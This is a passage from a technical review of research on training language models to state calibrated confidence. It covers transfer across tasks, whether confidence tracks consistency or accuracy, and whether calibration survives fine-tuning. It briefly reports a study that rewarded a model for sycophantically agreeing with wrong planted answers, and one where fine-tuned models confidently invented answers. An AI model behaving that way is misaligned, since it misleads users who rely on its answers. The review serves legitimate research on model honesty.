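| CALIBER, 30B | Maths | GPQA | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| CALIBER, 30B | Maths | TriviaQA | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 |
| CALIBER, 30B | Maths | SimpleQA | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 |
| CaOPD, Qwen3-8B | Tool use | Chemistry | 0.587 | 0.358 | – | – |
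| Probe-SD, Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | Three other factual tests | 0.542 | 0.113 | – | – |
| CalibSFT, Qwen3-8B | Maths | Eight maths tests | 0.344 | 0.142 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

GPQA has graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA has questions about obscure facts. The CalibSFT row only compares maths tests with each other, so it doesn't show the effect of changing subject.

ECE fell in every row, but the rows can't be used to rank the methods because the models and tests differ. Finlay and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training the same models with CALIBER and with a reimplementation of RLCR. On the three unfamiliar tests, the 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.093, 0.082 and 0.296 after CALIBER, compared with 0.149, 0.161 and 0.546 after RLCR. They chose which saved version of each model to report using only its results on mathematics, not on the unfamiliar tests.

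CALIBER trains a model to estimate its confidence before and after reasoning, with a separate target for each estimate. Swapping the targets raised ECE in all six comparisons on the unfamiliar tests, by 0.118 to 0.145 for the larger model. This result was clearer than the one on familiar mathematics problems. Finlay and colleagues suggest that training the first estimate teaches the model to recognise from the question alone whether it is likely to succeed, but they have not tested this directly.

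RLCR's confidence also carried over to other tests better than that of a separate classifier, which Damani and colleagues trained on an RLVR model's answers. The classifier nearly matched RLCR's AUROC on HotpotQA, but its AUROC fell from 0.66 there to 0.58 over the six other tests, where RLCR's was 0.68. One possible reason is that a model judging its own answers can use the representations that produced them. But the RLCR model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty, and its training targets keep changing as it improves, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the gap.

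### Which changes matter most

Even the smallest shift, to a new test of the same kind, makes calibration somewhat worse. After Probe-SD, Qwen3-14B's ECE was 0.024 on TriviaQA and averaged 0.113 on the three other sets of factual questions. The probe that supplied the training targets stayed better calibrated on those sets, with an average ECE of 0.056. Using the probe's average score for each question as the target reduced the model's average ECE slightly, to 0.099. A change in difficulty can do more harm. For example, CalibSFT left Qwen3-8B badly underconfident on the easy problems of GSM8K.

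The medical and legal tests make a larger change by moving to a new subject. After training on ratings, Llama's ECE was below 0.10 on both, while GPT-4.1-mini's was 0.18 and 0.20. Both models learned from the same sources, so the distance between subjects can't alone determine how much carries over.

A new type of task changes both what the model has to do and what it has to know. *The Illusion of Certainty* trained Qwen3-8B to choose software calls and then tested it on chemistry. Ordinary distillation left its expected calibration error (ECE) at 0.599, about the same as the untrained model's 0.587. CaOPD, which replaces the teacher's confidence with the student's success rate, reduced it to 0.358. Training with CaOPD on chemistry itself reduced it to 0.266, so training on tool use achieved about 70% of the improvement that training on chemistry did. But an average gap of 36 percentage points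 between confidence and accuracy is still too large for a user to rely on the model's confidence.

According to Xi and colleagues, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their accuracy over repeated answers and found that calibration did not transfer across families of tasks. This is partly why Xi and colleagues limited their own study to factual questions. CALIBER's results suggest that the finding is not a general rule, because it trained on mathematics and the larger model reached an ECE of 0.025 on GPQA. The training method may explain the difference. CALIBER rewards the model for judging each answer after reasoning about it, while a target based on repeated answers is the same for every answer to a question.

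It is largely unknown whether a model calibrated in English would state sensible confidence in another language, and the tests in the table cannot show this because they are in English. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes hedges as context-dependent, which is a reason for caution about wording. Even a percentage may need to change, because a model's accuracy can differ between languages.

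Transfer failed most clearly when the question format changed, with almost no benefit carrying over between ratings and comparisons. Gains therefore begin to shrink on a new test of the same kind and can vanish when the form of the judgement changes. Between those extremes, a test's distance from the training domain does not reliably predict how well calibration will carry over. TriviaQA and SimpleQA are both factual tests and seem about equally far from mathematics, yet the smaller CALIBER model's ECE was 0.082 on TriviaQA and 0.296 on SimpleQA.

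### Ranking and scale can separate

To be calibrated on a new test, a model must rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct and give each the right confidence value. Steyvers and colleagues separated the two by training GPT-4.1-mini on raw agreement among its answers, without first converting agreement into observed accuracy. On familiar sources, its AUROC was about the same as with the conversion, but its ECE was 0.27 higher on average. Agreement was enough to teach the ranking, but the model needed the conversion to get the confidence values right. The right conversion differs between subjects, so these values can be wrong on a new subject even when the ranking is still correct.

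In several experiments, confidence scores carried over better as a way to rank answers than as estimates of accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini's rankings improved on misconceptions while its ECE rose. Xi and colleagues applied a probe fitted on trivia to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The probe still ranked the model's answers usefully, but its scores no longer matched the model's accuracy. RLCR's AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and averaged 0.68 on the six other tests, while its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21.

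Training can also improve calibration without helping the model rank its correct answers above its errors. On GPQA, CALIBER cut the smaller model's ECE from 0.419 to 0.093 by greatly lowering its stated confidence, but left its AUROC at 0.585. Training GPT-4.1-mini on school mathematics lowered its ECE on trivia but made its ranking slightly worse.

If only the scale fails, a developer may be able to correct it with a modest set of labelled answers from the new subject.

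Damani and colleagues found another sign that the scale of the model's confidence scores was off. They drew several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 1. After RLCR, the totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but tended to exceed 1 on unfamiliar tests, although by less than after RLVR. On those tests, the model was giving too much combined confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

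### Does a change in accuracy explain the loss?

Perhaps the model's ability to judge its answers carries over fully, and the numbers are wrong only because the new test is easier or harder. In the simplest version of this explanation, right answers receive the same spread of confidence values as before, and so do wrong answers. Only the proportion of right answers changes. If accuracy moves from *a* to *a*′, a confidence *q* that was calibrated on the old test should become *q*′, where

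$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{a'/(1-a')}{a/(1-a)} .$$

Suppose a model learned its confidence on questions it got right 30% of the time, and it gets 80% right on a new test. The last factor, the new odds of being right divided by the old odds, is 4 / 0.43, or about 9.3, so answers given at 50% confidence should now have about 90%. The AUROC does not change, because the same factor corrects every answer. If this explanation is right, a new test with the same accuracy as the old one should cause no extra calibration error, and the AUROC should be the same on every test.

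The individual results for RLCR allow a check. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the version of HotpotQA with some of the evidence removed, which is the first row here:

| Test | Accuracy after RLCR | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, evidence removed | 44.4% | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
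| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

Accuracy clearly affects calibration error. The largest calibration errors came on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was lowest and highest, respectively. On CommonsenseQA, the untrained model had an ECE of 0.00, and RLCR raised it to 0.30. As with misconceptions, the untrained model's high confidence was well calibrated because the test was easy.

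But both predictions are wrong. Accuracy on MATH-500 and GPQA was within three percentage points of accuracy on the training task, yet ECE was about twice as high. AUROC also fell from 0.80 to 0.55 on GPQA, which is close to chance, and a change in accuracy alone could not cause this drop.

A change in accuracy does not have to damage calibration either. Xi and colleagues fitted a probe on TriviaQA, where Qwen3-14B was right 73% of the time and the probe's ECE was 0.015. On EntityQuestions, another factual test, the model was right only 27% of the time, and the probe's ECE was 0.014. The probe gave low scores to many of the questions the model couldn't answer, so its average score fell along with the model's accuracy, and a score of 0.7 still meant about a 70% chance of being right. The formula above would have made these scores worse calibrated.

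After RLCR, the model's stated confidence was higher on the test where it was more accurate, but not by enough. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE, so the average was at most about 46% on SimpleQA and at least 61% on CommonsenseQA. Average confidence was therefore at least 15 percentage points higher on CommonsenseQA, while accuracy was 79 points higher.

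A model that stated 44% confidence for every answer, roughly its accuracy on the training task, would have had an average ECE of 0.24 over the six unfamiliar tests, only slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21. Most of the fall from the untrained model's 0.40 could therefore have come from stating moderate numbers everywhere. RLCR's advantage over this crude baseline is clearer in the average Brier score (0.21 against 0.26) and AUROC (0.68 against 0.50).

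## What does a model learn when it is trained to report its confidence?

A model whose confidence estimates improve with training may have learned to detect its own uncertainty, or it may have learned which kinds of question it usually gets wrong, as an outside observer could from its test results. Either would produce good estimates on familiar questions. Only the first could also work on new subjects, because a model's results in arithmetic don't show how well it will do in ophthalmology.

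Yax and colleagues tested which of these a model learns, and found that it learns some of each. The part that carried over to new subjects was a measure of how firmly the model favours one answer, which can differ greatly from the chance that the answer is right.

### Ten models that predict their own accuracy

The experiment used ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions immediately, without reasoning. The five question sets were academic questions from MMLU-Pro and generated arithmetic problems, each in a four-option and a ten-option version, and four-option medical questions from MedMCQA.

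Training and test questions came from different topics. In medicine, the models trained on 18 subjects, such as surgery and pharmacology, and were tested on ophthalmology, physiology and dermatology. The arithmetic topics were much more similar. The models trained on addition, subtraction and harder multiplication, and were tested on multiplication by a single digit.

For each question, Yax and colleagues used the original model's probabilities for the answer options to compute its output consistency and its accuracy, defined as the probability of the correct option. They then trained a copy of the model to predict this accuracy before answering, without using consistency as a training target. The training adjusted a small set of added weights, called adapters, and a linear probe that read the prediction from the model's last layer.

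Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy on the test topics (0.04 on average). After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, and every model improved on every question set. Some of the improvement may come from reading confidence with a probe instead of asking the models for a number.

### Accuracy on similar questions, consistency on distant ones

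The results for Qwen3.5-9B on the test topics show the main finding:

| Question set | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On medical questions, a model trained to predict its accuracy predicted its consistency more closely. The same was true of the ten models on average. Confidence's correlation with consistency was 0.12 higher than its correlation with accuracy on the medical and academic questions, but 0.27 lower on arithmetic.

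A correlation of 0.81 with accuracy is still high, but it doesn't show that training taught the model anything beyond what its consistency would have revealed. Given the two medical figures, the correlation between consistency and accuracy could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.96.

The difference between medicine and arithmetic seems to come from how similar the test questions were to the training questions. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on medical and academic questions, the models' confidence followed consistency. Models trained on medical or academic questions reported confidence that followed consistency on every test, including arithmetic. The models could therefore judge their accuracy in arithmetic only after training on similar problems.

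The pattern also held for individual questions. The researchers measured how far each of the 38,581 test questions was from the 100 most similar training questions, using a separate model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The greater the distance, the more the trained confidence tended to match consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

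On medical and academic questions, models first learned to report confidence that followed their consistency. The correlation between the two peaked early in training and then stayed stable. As training continued, confidence on the training questions moved towards accuracy until the two matched almost perfectly, but on the test topics it stayed closer to consistency. So the later training mostly taught the models how accurately they answered individual training questions. On arithmetic, confidence began to follow accuracy almost immediately, including on the test problems.

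A probe on the last layer might pick up consistency because the model computes its answer probabilities there. To check this, Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy fell to 0.55, but confidence on medical and academic questions still followed consistency. On arithmetic, confidence had followed accuracy more closely than consistency, but the difference in correlation shrank from 0.27 to 0.02. Information about consistency is therefore available well before the output, while following accuracy seems to depend on later layers.

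They describe consistency tracking as a form of first-person knowledge, since the model uses information about its own state. Accuracy tracking resembles third-person knowledge, which an observer could gain by watching the model perform. Training on 108,000 problems may also explain the arithmetic result, if it taught the adapted copy enough arithmetic to work out the right option and compare it with the one the original model favoured.

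That possibility is hard to test because the adapted copies could no longer answer questions. A developer would have to run the original model for its answers and the adapted copy for its confidence. The models also never stated their trained confidence in words, and they did not reason through the questions, though doing so might have exposed some errors. The experiment shows which signals training can extract from a model, but a chat model that learns to answer and report its confidence together might use them differently.

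### Questions the model reliably gets wrong

Accuracy and consistency differ most when a model assigns high probability to a wrong answer. In the earlier example, the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, so its consistency is 0.88 but its accuracy is only 0.01.

Now suppose the trained copy can tell only how concentrated the probabilities are. Among questions with this much concentration, the favoured option is right 90% of the time. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is then

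$$0.9 \times 0.97 + 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.874 .$$

This estimate is good for the group as a whole, but it is more than 0.86 too high for the 10% of questions the model gets wrong. More training can't reduce that error on new questions unless something else distinguishes the questions the model gets wrong from the rest.

By the same reasoning, a copy that relies on consistency should never predict less than 25%. If the model spreads its probability evenly over four options, its accuracy is exactly 25%. As the probabilities become more concentrated, the best prediction rises if the favoured option is right more often than chance.

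Qwen3.5-9B's medical predictions matched this closely. Its confidence was high on questions it reliably answered correctly and on many it reliably got wrong, and lower on questions it got right only some of the time. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model. Pretraining texts contain falsehoods, and a model can become as sure of these as of facts, so its internal signal may be the same for both. People may have a similar limitation. The researchers cite a 2021 experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw reflected how consistent their judgements were more closely than how accurate they were. But the results on language models show only that the models did not learn to distinguish firm true beliefs from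 firm false ones with this training, and they might with a different method.

Reasoning does not seem to solve the problem. Xi and colleagues asked the reasoning model Qwen3-14B each question from the multiple-choice test MMLU with the options in four different orders. They compared the original model with a version trained by Probe-SD:

| Most common answer in each order | Original model's accuracy | Original model's stated confidence | Accuracy after Probe-SD | Stated confidence after Probe-SD |
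|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 99% | 0.94 | 98% | 0.91 |
| Changed with the order | 42% | 0.85 | 45% | 0.62 |
| The same wrong answer | 4% | 0.89 | 6% | 0.69 |

Training lowered the model's confidence in its stable errors, but the model was still more confident in them than in its answers to the questions where the answer changed, which it got right far more often. The probe that supplied the targets had the same weakness, and its scores on the stable errors averaged 0.67.

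Larger models may not avoid the problem either. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied errors that a model repeats when it answers the same question many times, and found that they persist or even become more common as models grow. Four representative error-detection methods all had clear difficulty detecting them. A probe that also used another model worked better, perhaps because models trained differently do not make all the same errors.

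### Which questions the model can answer, and which answers are right

A confidence score can separate the questions a model usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong without separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and is right nine times on the easy one and once on the hard one. If it states 90% confidence in every answer to the easy question and 10% in every answer to the hard one, the AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.90. Within each question, the AUROC is only 0.5 because every answer has the same confidence.

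Xi and colleagues found that their probes worked mainly in this way. On TriviaQA, the probe for Qwen3-14B had an AUROC of 0.948 over all answers. They then compared answers to the same question, using only questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Over about 1,000 such questions from four tests, the AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. Counting how often each answer appeared did about as well, with AUROCs of 0.637 and 0.669 respectively.

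Choosing the answer with the highest probe score was hardly better than choosing the most common one. In the experiment by Yax and colleagues, the models predicted their accuracy before answering, so their confidence could distinguish between questions but not between different answers to the same question.

The probe's score reflected more than the count of matching answers. On 13.4% of the TriviaQA questions, its score was far higher than the answers' average frequency. The model was right 77% of the time on these questions, so the average frequency of 38% was 39 percentage points too low, while the probe's score was only about eight points too high.

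The probe may have picked up consistency in meaning that the frequency count did not capture, rather than something beyond consistency. If all the right answers to a question had counted as the same answer, an accuracy of 77% would imply an average frequency of at least 59%. The reported average was lower, so different wordings of the right answer must have been counted as different answers.

### Evidence that training sharpens an existing signal

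Several studies look inside models for the source of trained confidence. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* tests whether a model already has weak information about its own uncertainty that training connects to its reports and decisions. It uses Llama 3.1 8B and two tasks. In the first, the model states its confidence, and the researchers compare this with the uncertainty in its option probabilities when it answers the question separately. In the second, the Delegate Game, the model either answers a question or hands it over.

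The game comes from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) and is designed to make superficial signs of difficulty less useful. After controlling for those signs, decisions in the game were more closely related to the spread of the model's answer probabilities than stated confidence was, in most of the models tested.

Llama's stated confidence matched its answer uncertainty better than chance after pretraining alone. Instruction tuning improved the match, and fine-tuning on the tasks improved it further. Training on the Delegate Game also improved stated confidence, although the training examples contained only choices to answer or delegate, with no confidence numbers. Such transfer isn't guaranteed, since Steyvers and colleagues found almost none between rating single answers and comparing questions.

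After training, a linear readout of Llama's activations at the point where it reports its confidence could also recover more information about its answer uncertainty. Changing the activations along the relevant directions changed the confidence reports but left the accuracy of the answers largely intact, which is causal evidence that the reports depend on an internal state. But the study compares confidence with the model's uncertainty over the options, not with whether its answer is right, so high confidence in a wrong answer would count as a success if the model strongly favored that answer.

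*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* found similar results in a larger aligned model. The paper identified directions in the activations that reflect uncertainty while the model answers factual questions. These directions were related to the model's stated confidence and its decisions to delegate, and steering along them changed how it delegated. Removing them had weaker and less consistent effects, so the model probably has other ways of reaching the same decisions.

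Reinforcement learning may also build on information already in the model. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions with the same squared-error reward as RLCR. Its ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of its wrong answers that it gave with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

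The fall in confident errors is weak evidence that the model can recognise those errors, because at this accuracy a model that stated 36% confidence every time would have no errors above 70%. A comparison method gives better evidence that the model had information about its errors before training. Guo and colleagues trained a probe on the original model's activations, and the probe flagged 86% of the wrong answers. Of the answers it flagged, 89% were wrong, compared with 73% of all answers.

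The training changed the probabilities of the confidence digits far more than those of individual reasoning tokens. Before training, the model gave high confidence digits for both right and wrong answers. Afterwards, the late layers shifted many wrong answers towards low digits. The activations at the confidence digit kept almost the same geometry in every layer, so the model apparently did not have to build a new representation.

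The reward itself may explain some of this. Guo and colleagues approximate a small step of reinforcement learning by

$$\pi'(z \mid x) \propto \pi(z \mid x)\, e^{\eta r(z)},$$

where *π* and *π′* are the probabilities of response *z* to question *x* before and after the step, *r* is the reward and *η* is the step size. A wrong answer at 90% confidence has a reward of −0.81, and one at 30% has a reward of −0.09. With *η* = 1, the step roughly halves the probability of the overconfident response relative to the cautious one. In this idealised account, training only makes existing responses more or less likely and can't create new ones.

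Preserved geometry is limited evidence, because a model that had only learned to connect certain topics with lower confidence scores might also keep most of its representations intact. Guo and colleagues also moved activations at single tokens between the original and trained models, but they describe the results as suggestive rather than definitive.

Some kinds of confidence training do change a model's representations. In a separate experiment, the same team taught a model to write a marker during its reasoning whenever it was uncertain. The training penalized errors without the marker most heavily and gave the highest reward to correct answers without it. The activations in the late layers changed progressively, which suggests that the model built a new internal state for the task rather than only sharpening what was already there.

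### Which claims are compatible?

Trained confidence can follow output consistency and still reflect a real internal signal, because output consistency is a property of the model's internal state. The Llama studies measure that signal by the uncertainty of the model's answers. Their results support what Yax and colleagues call first-person knowledge, and give some evidence that this knowledge influences what the model reports and does.

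The experiment with invented events by Park and colleagues also fits this account. Their model could partly report which of the new facts it had learned, although its confidence training covered only ordinary trivia. It had no record of past results on those events, so it probably used some internal sign of having learned them. That sign could be consistency, because a model's answers about a fact vary less once it has learned the fact. Even Kumaran's finding that stated confidence follows commitment more than correctness is compatible with this account, if a model is less likely to change answers it would give again.

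These results suggest that calibration training teaches models more than how to phrase their confidence. Learned phrasing would not explain why training on delegation improves confidence reports, or why changing the activations changes the reports. But the training does not teach models to recognise their errors in general. They can learn to lower their confidence when they have no clear answer, yet remain confident in the mistakes they make consistently.

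This limitation helps explain why trained confidence often ranks answers usefully in a new subject but gives the wrong probabilities. In the earlier example, the copy predicts 0.874 when the probabilities are highly concentrated, because the favoured option is right 90% of the time. In a subject where the favoured option is right only 60% of the time, average accuracy at the same concentration is 0.6 × 0.97 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.586. The copy would still predict 0.874, so it would be overconfident by 29 percentage points even if it measured the model's consistency perfectly.

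More varied training could reduce such errors by leaving fewer questions that are very different from anything the model has trained on. Yax and colleagues speculate that a general ability to track consistency, together with knowledge of past performance in familiar subjects, may come close to the best self-knowledge a model can have. But further training can change the model's abilities and make its knowledge of past performance outdated.

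## Does calibration survive later training?

Further training can disturb calibration that a model already had or that a developer deliberately trained into it. Most of the evidence concerns calibration the model already had. Ordinary fine-tuning often changes that calibration, sometimes badly, and accuracy tests can miss the damage. Developers considering calibration training need to know whether its effects last, but the experiment that seems to test this tests something else.

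### Stated confidence after learning new facts

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small aligned model, on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Before and after, they tested it on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions and has nothing to do with the authors, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 in each answer. They compared ordinary SFT with methods meant to prevent forgetting, including their own, FINCH. In this selection of their results, one point of Brier score is 0.01 on the usual scale:

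| Training method | Accuracy on the new facts | Change in TruthfulQA accuracy (points) | Change in Brier score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | – | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5% | −13.9 | +14.7 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 82.3% | −16.4 | +14.9 |
| Penalty for moving away from the original weights | 83.5% | −12.0 | +13.6 |
| STM, which ignores the hardest tokens | 53.8% | −0.7 | +1.9 |
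| FINCH | 83.3% | −2.6 | +9.1 |

A higher Brier score is worse, but a rise doesn't always mean worse calibration. If a model states 100% confidence in every answer, its Brier score equals its error rate. A 13.9-point fall in accuracy would then raise the score by 13.9 points, nearly the whole rise after ordinary SFT, without any change in stated confidence.

The FINCH result is harder to explain this way. TruthfulQA accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, but the Brier score rose by 9.1. The FINCH model scored 0.1 points higher on average than the original on four general benchmarks, so those tests would not have revealed the damage.

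### Token probabilities and output consistency

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examines other confidence signals before and after SFT. It tests 216 configurations, combining six models, three tasks (translation, questions about a passage and school mathematics) and twelve ways of computing confidence from token probabilities or output consistency. It uses the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which is calculated by discarding a model's answers in order of confidence, lowest first, and tracking the quality of the rest. A PRR of 1 means this works as well as discarding the worst answers first, and 0 means it works only as well as discarding answers at random. The study calls this calibration, but PRR depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so it measures discrimination.

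Fine-tuning lowered PRR in 112 configurations (43 of them statistically significant) and raised it in 104 (47 of them significant). The study concludes that developers can't predict from the original model whether fine-tuning will make a confidence score more or less useful.

The even split may partly reflect how the study scored uncertainty. Its published figures for average token probability and average token entropy are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign for every model and task, such as 0.209 and −0.208 for BART on translation. Entropy rises as confidence falls, so its sign should be reversed before the two are compared. If the researchers did not do this, every improvement in one score would appear as a deterioration in the other.

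The starting point also matters. Before fine-tuning, some of the models were not really attempting the task, so their confidence had little to do with the quality of their translations or answers. When the researchers compared the first pass through the training data with the last, PRR fell in 110 configurations, but only two of these drops were significant. Most of the clear changes therefore seem to happen while a model is first learning the task. PRR could still drop by up to 0.290 from one pass to the next, so developers should measure it on the final version of the model.

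### A reward for agreeing with mistakes

Training that rewards overconfidence should damage calibration more than training on neutral facts. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested this on Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. The model gained a point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt and lost a point for contradicting it. Confident wording earned up to half a point more. For comparison, Sahoo trained another copy on correct trivia answers.

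Calibration did not collapse, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 MMLU questions, the ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 after the trivia training and 0.103 after the sycophancy training. The 0.006 increase after the sycophancy training could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.38).

This is only weak evidence that calibration is robust. The training may have been too mild, because the original model already tended to resist the planted answers, correcting them in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo also measured the probabilities of the option letters, while the reward acted on the wording of full responses, so the model could have learned to sound more certain without any change in those probabilities.

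### Losing the ability to say "I don't know"

Fine-tuning can remove abstention altogether. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained the aligned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of invented facts, including TOFU, and on news from the first half of 2025. They asked questions the models had no way of answering. The original models usually abstained. After ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, both models never abstained, whichever of the three sets they had been trained on.

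In one example, researchers asked Llama whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, who died after Llama's training data ended. The original model said it was not aware of any such announcement. After fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it answered that a 14-year-old boy had died. A version trained with LoRA said it was Ringo Starr.

The models may just have learned that every question gets a short factual answer, since the training data contained no examples of abstention. Shen and colleagues found signs of a deeper change when they projected Llama's activations onto a few directions that had separated familiar facts from unknown ones in the original model. After fine-tuning, the two groups overlapped completely along those directions. This doesn't show that the information is gone, because it may have moved elsewhere in the activations. A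 probe fitted to the fine-tuned model would be a better test.

### How coverage can collapse before accuracy

Some systems return a set of possible answers instead of one. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing these sets so that they include the right answer at a promised rate, such as 90%. The rate they actually achieve is their coverage. The method has three steps:

1. Take *n* labelled questions that the model has not trained on, and give each the score *s* = −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to the right answer. A high score means the model thought the right answer unlikely.
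2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number ⌈0.9(*n* + 1)⌉ as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 200 questions, this is the 181st score.
3. For each new question, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new questions come from the same source as the labelled ones, the sets include the right answer at least 90% of the time on average. This holds even for a poor model, though its sets will be larger. But the guarantee assumes the model stays the same, and fine-tuning changes the model's scores without updating the threshold.

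Suppose the threshold is 5%, so the set includes every answer to which the model gives at least that probability. On a hard question, the model gives 90% to a wrong option and 8% to the right one, so the set includes both. Fine-tuning then makes the model slightly more certain, and the probabilities become 97% and 2%. The model's first choice is the same, so its accuracy hasn't changed, but the set no longer includes the right answer.

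Shihab and colleagues measured this in five models from the Pythia, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They fine-tuned each model on one task after another, then retested it on the earlier tasks with the old thresholds. In the worst case, the coverage of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.92 to 0.61 over five tasks, while its accuracy stayed within three percentage points of its starting value. Across seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, coverage fell on average about 3.4 times as much as accuracy.

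Greater size did not prevent the loss of coverage. On average, Llama 3 8B lost 24.6 points of coverage, compared with 20.7 for the smallest Pythia model, though it lost less accuracy (4.0 points compared with 7.3). Shihab and colleagues suggest that larger models concentrate their probability more, so a small change in the weights can move many scores across the threshold.

To test their explanation, they compared possible predictors of coverage loss in one Pythia model. Changes in accuracy explained 18% of the variation in coverage, and the largest shift in the distribution of scores explained 89%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because coverage at an old threshold is one point on that distribution and so can't change by more than the largest shift.

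### Refreshing the threshold

Because the threshold has gone out of date, recomputing it can restore coverage. Shihab and colleagues keep 200 labelled questions from each task, never train on them, and use them to set a new threshold for that task after every update. They call this calibration replay. On the hardest sequence, Llama 3 8B lost this much coverage:

| What happens after each update | Coverage lost (points) |
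|---|---|
| Nothing; the old thresholds stay | 33.1 |
| One new threshold, from the latest task only | 12.8 |
| A new temperature for each task | 11.4 |
| One new threshold, from all tasks together | 5.6 |
| A new threshold for each task, from 200 questions | 1.8 |
| A new threshold for each task, from 1,000 fresh questions | 1.1 |

A shared threshold works less well because it guarantees coverage only on average. If two tasks are equally common, coverage of 99% on one and 81% on the other still averages 90%.

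Calibration replay does not change the model's weights, so it has no effect on the confidence the model states. A system that uses it must also identify which task each question belongs to. Restored coverage does not show that the model's uncertainty is still informative, because a set with all four options of a multiple-choice question always includes the right answer but does not help the user choose among them.

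Stated confidence may go out of date in the same way. Yax and colleagues found that, on unfamiliar subjects, the confidence a model has been trained to state mostly follows how consistent its answers are. If later fine-tuning makes a model's answers more consistent but no more accurate, its stated confidence will probably be too high.

### The sequential test of CaOPD

*The Illusion of Certainty* reports that CaOPD, which replaces the teacher's confidence with the student's success rate, prevents calibration forgetting. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on tool use and then on chemistry. The final expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.126 with CaOPD and 0.513 with ordinary distillation.

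However, the test was on chemistry, which the model had just finished learning. The appendix reports the reverse order, chemistry and then tool use, but that test is on tool use, again the subject learned last. CaOPD also supplied confidence targets in both stages. The figures therefore don't show whether calibration on one subject lasts through training on another, with or without continued calibration targets.

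They do show whether a model can become calibrated on a subject after training on something else. These are the ECEs after training on the tested subject alone and after training on the other subject first:

| Model and tested subject | Ordinary, one stage | Ordinary, two stages | CaOPD, one stage | CaOPD, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 0.486 | 0.513 | 0.266 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 0.321 | 0.352 | 0.228 | 0.253 |
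| Olmo 3 7B, chemistry | 0.429 | 0.500 | 0.176 | 0.147 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 0.304 | 0.294 | 0.177 | 0.285 |

CaOPD worked even better on chemistry after earlier training on tool use. But earlier training on chemistry made its tool-use results worse, and for Olmo it removed nearly all of CaOPD's advantage in ECE. That Olmo model was right 68% of the time, but its average confidence was only 43%. Every reported tool-use accuracy corresponds to a whole number of right answers out of 68, which suggests that the test had only 68 questions and may be too small to read much into these results.

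"Forgetting" is also a doubtful description of what happened under ordinary distillation, since the model had little calibration to lose. Qwen's ECE on chemistry was already close to 0.6 before the second stage, and that stage lowered it. Discrimination got worse in the second stage, as the chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.353 to 0.230.

Testing whether calibration persists would require a second training stage without calibration targets. The results discussed earlier for RLCR, CALIBER, Probe-SD and CalibSFT all come from models that had just finished calibration training, so it is unknown how much of their improvement would survive an ordinary update.

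### Are refusals a useful guide?

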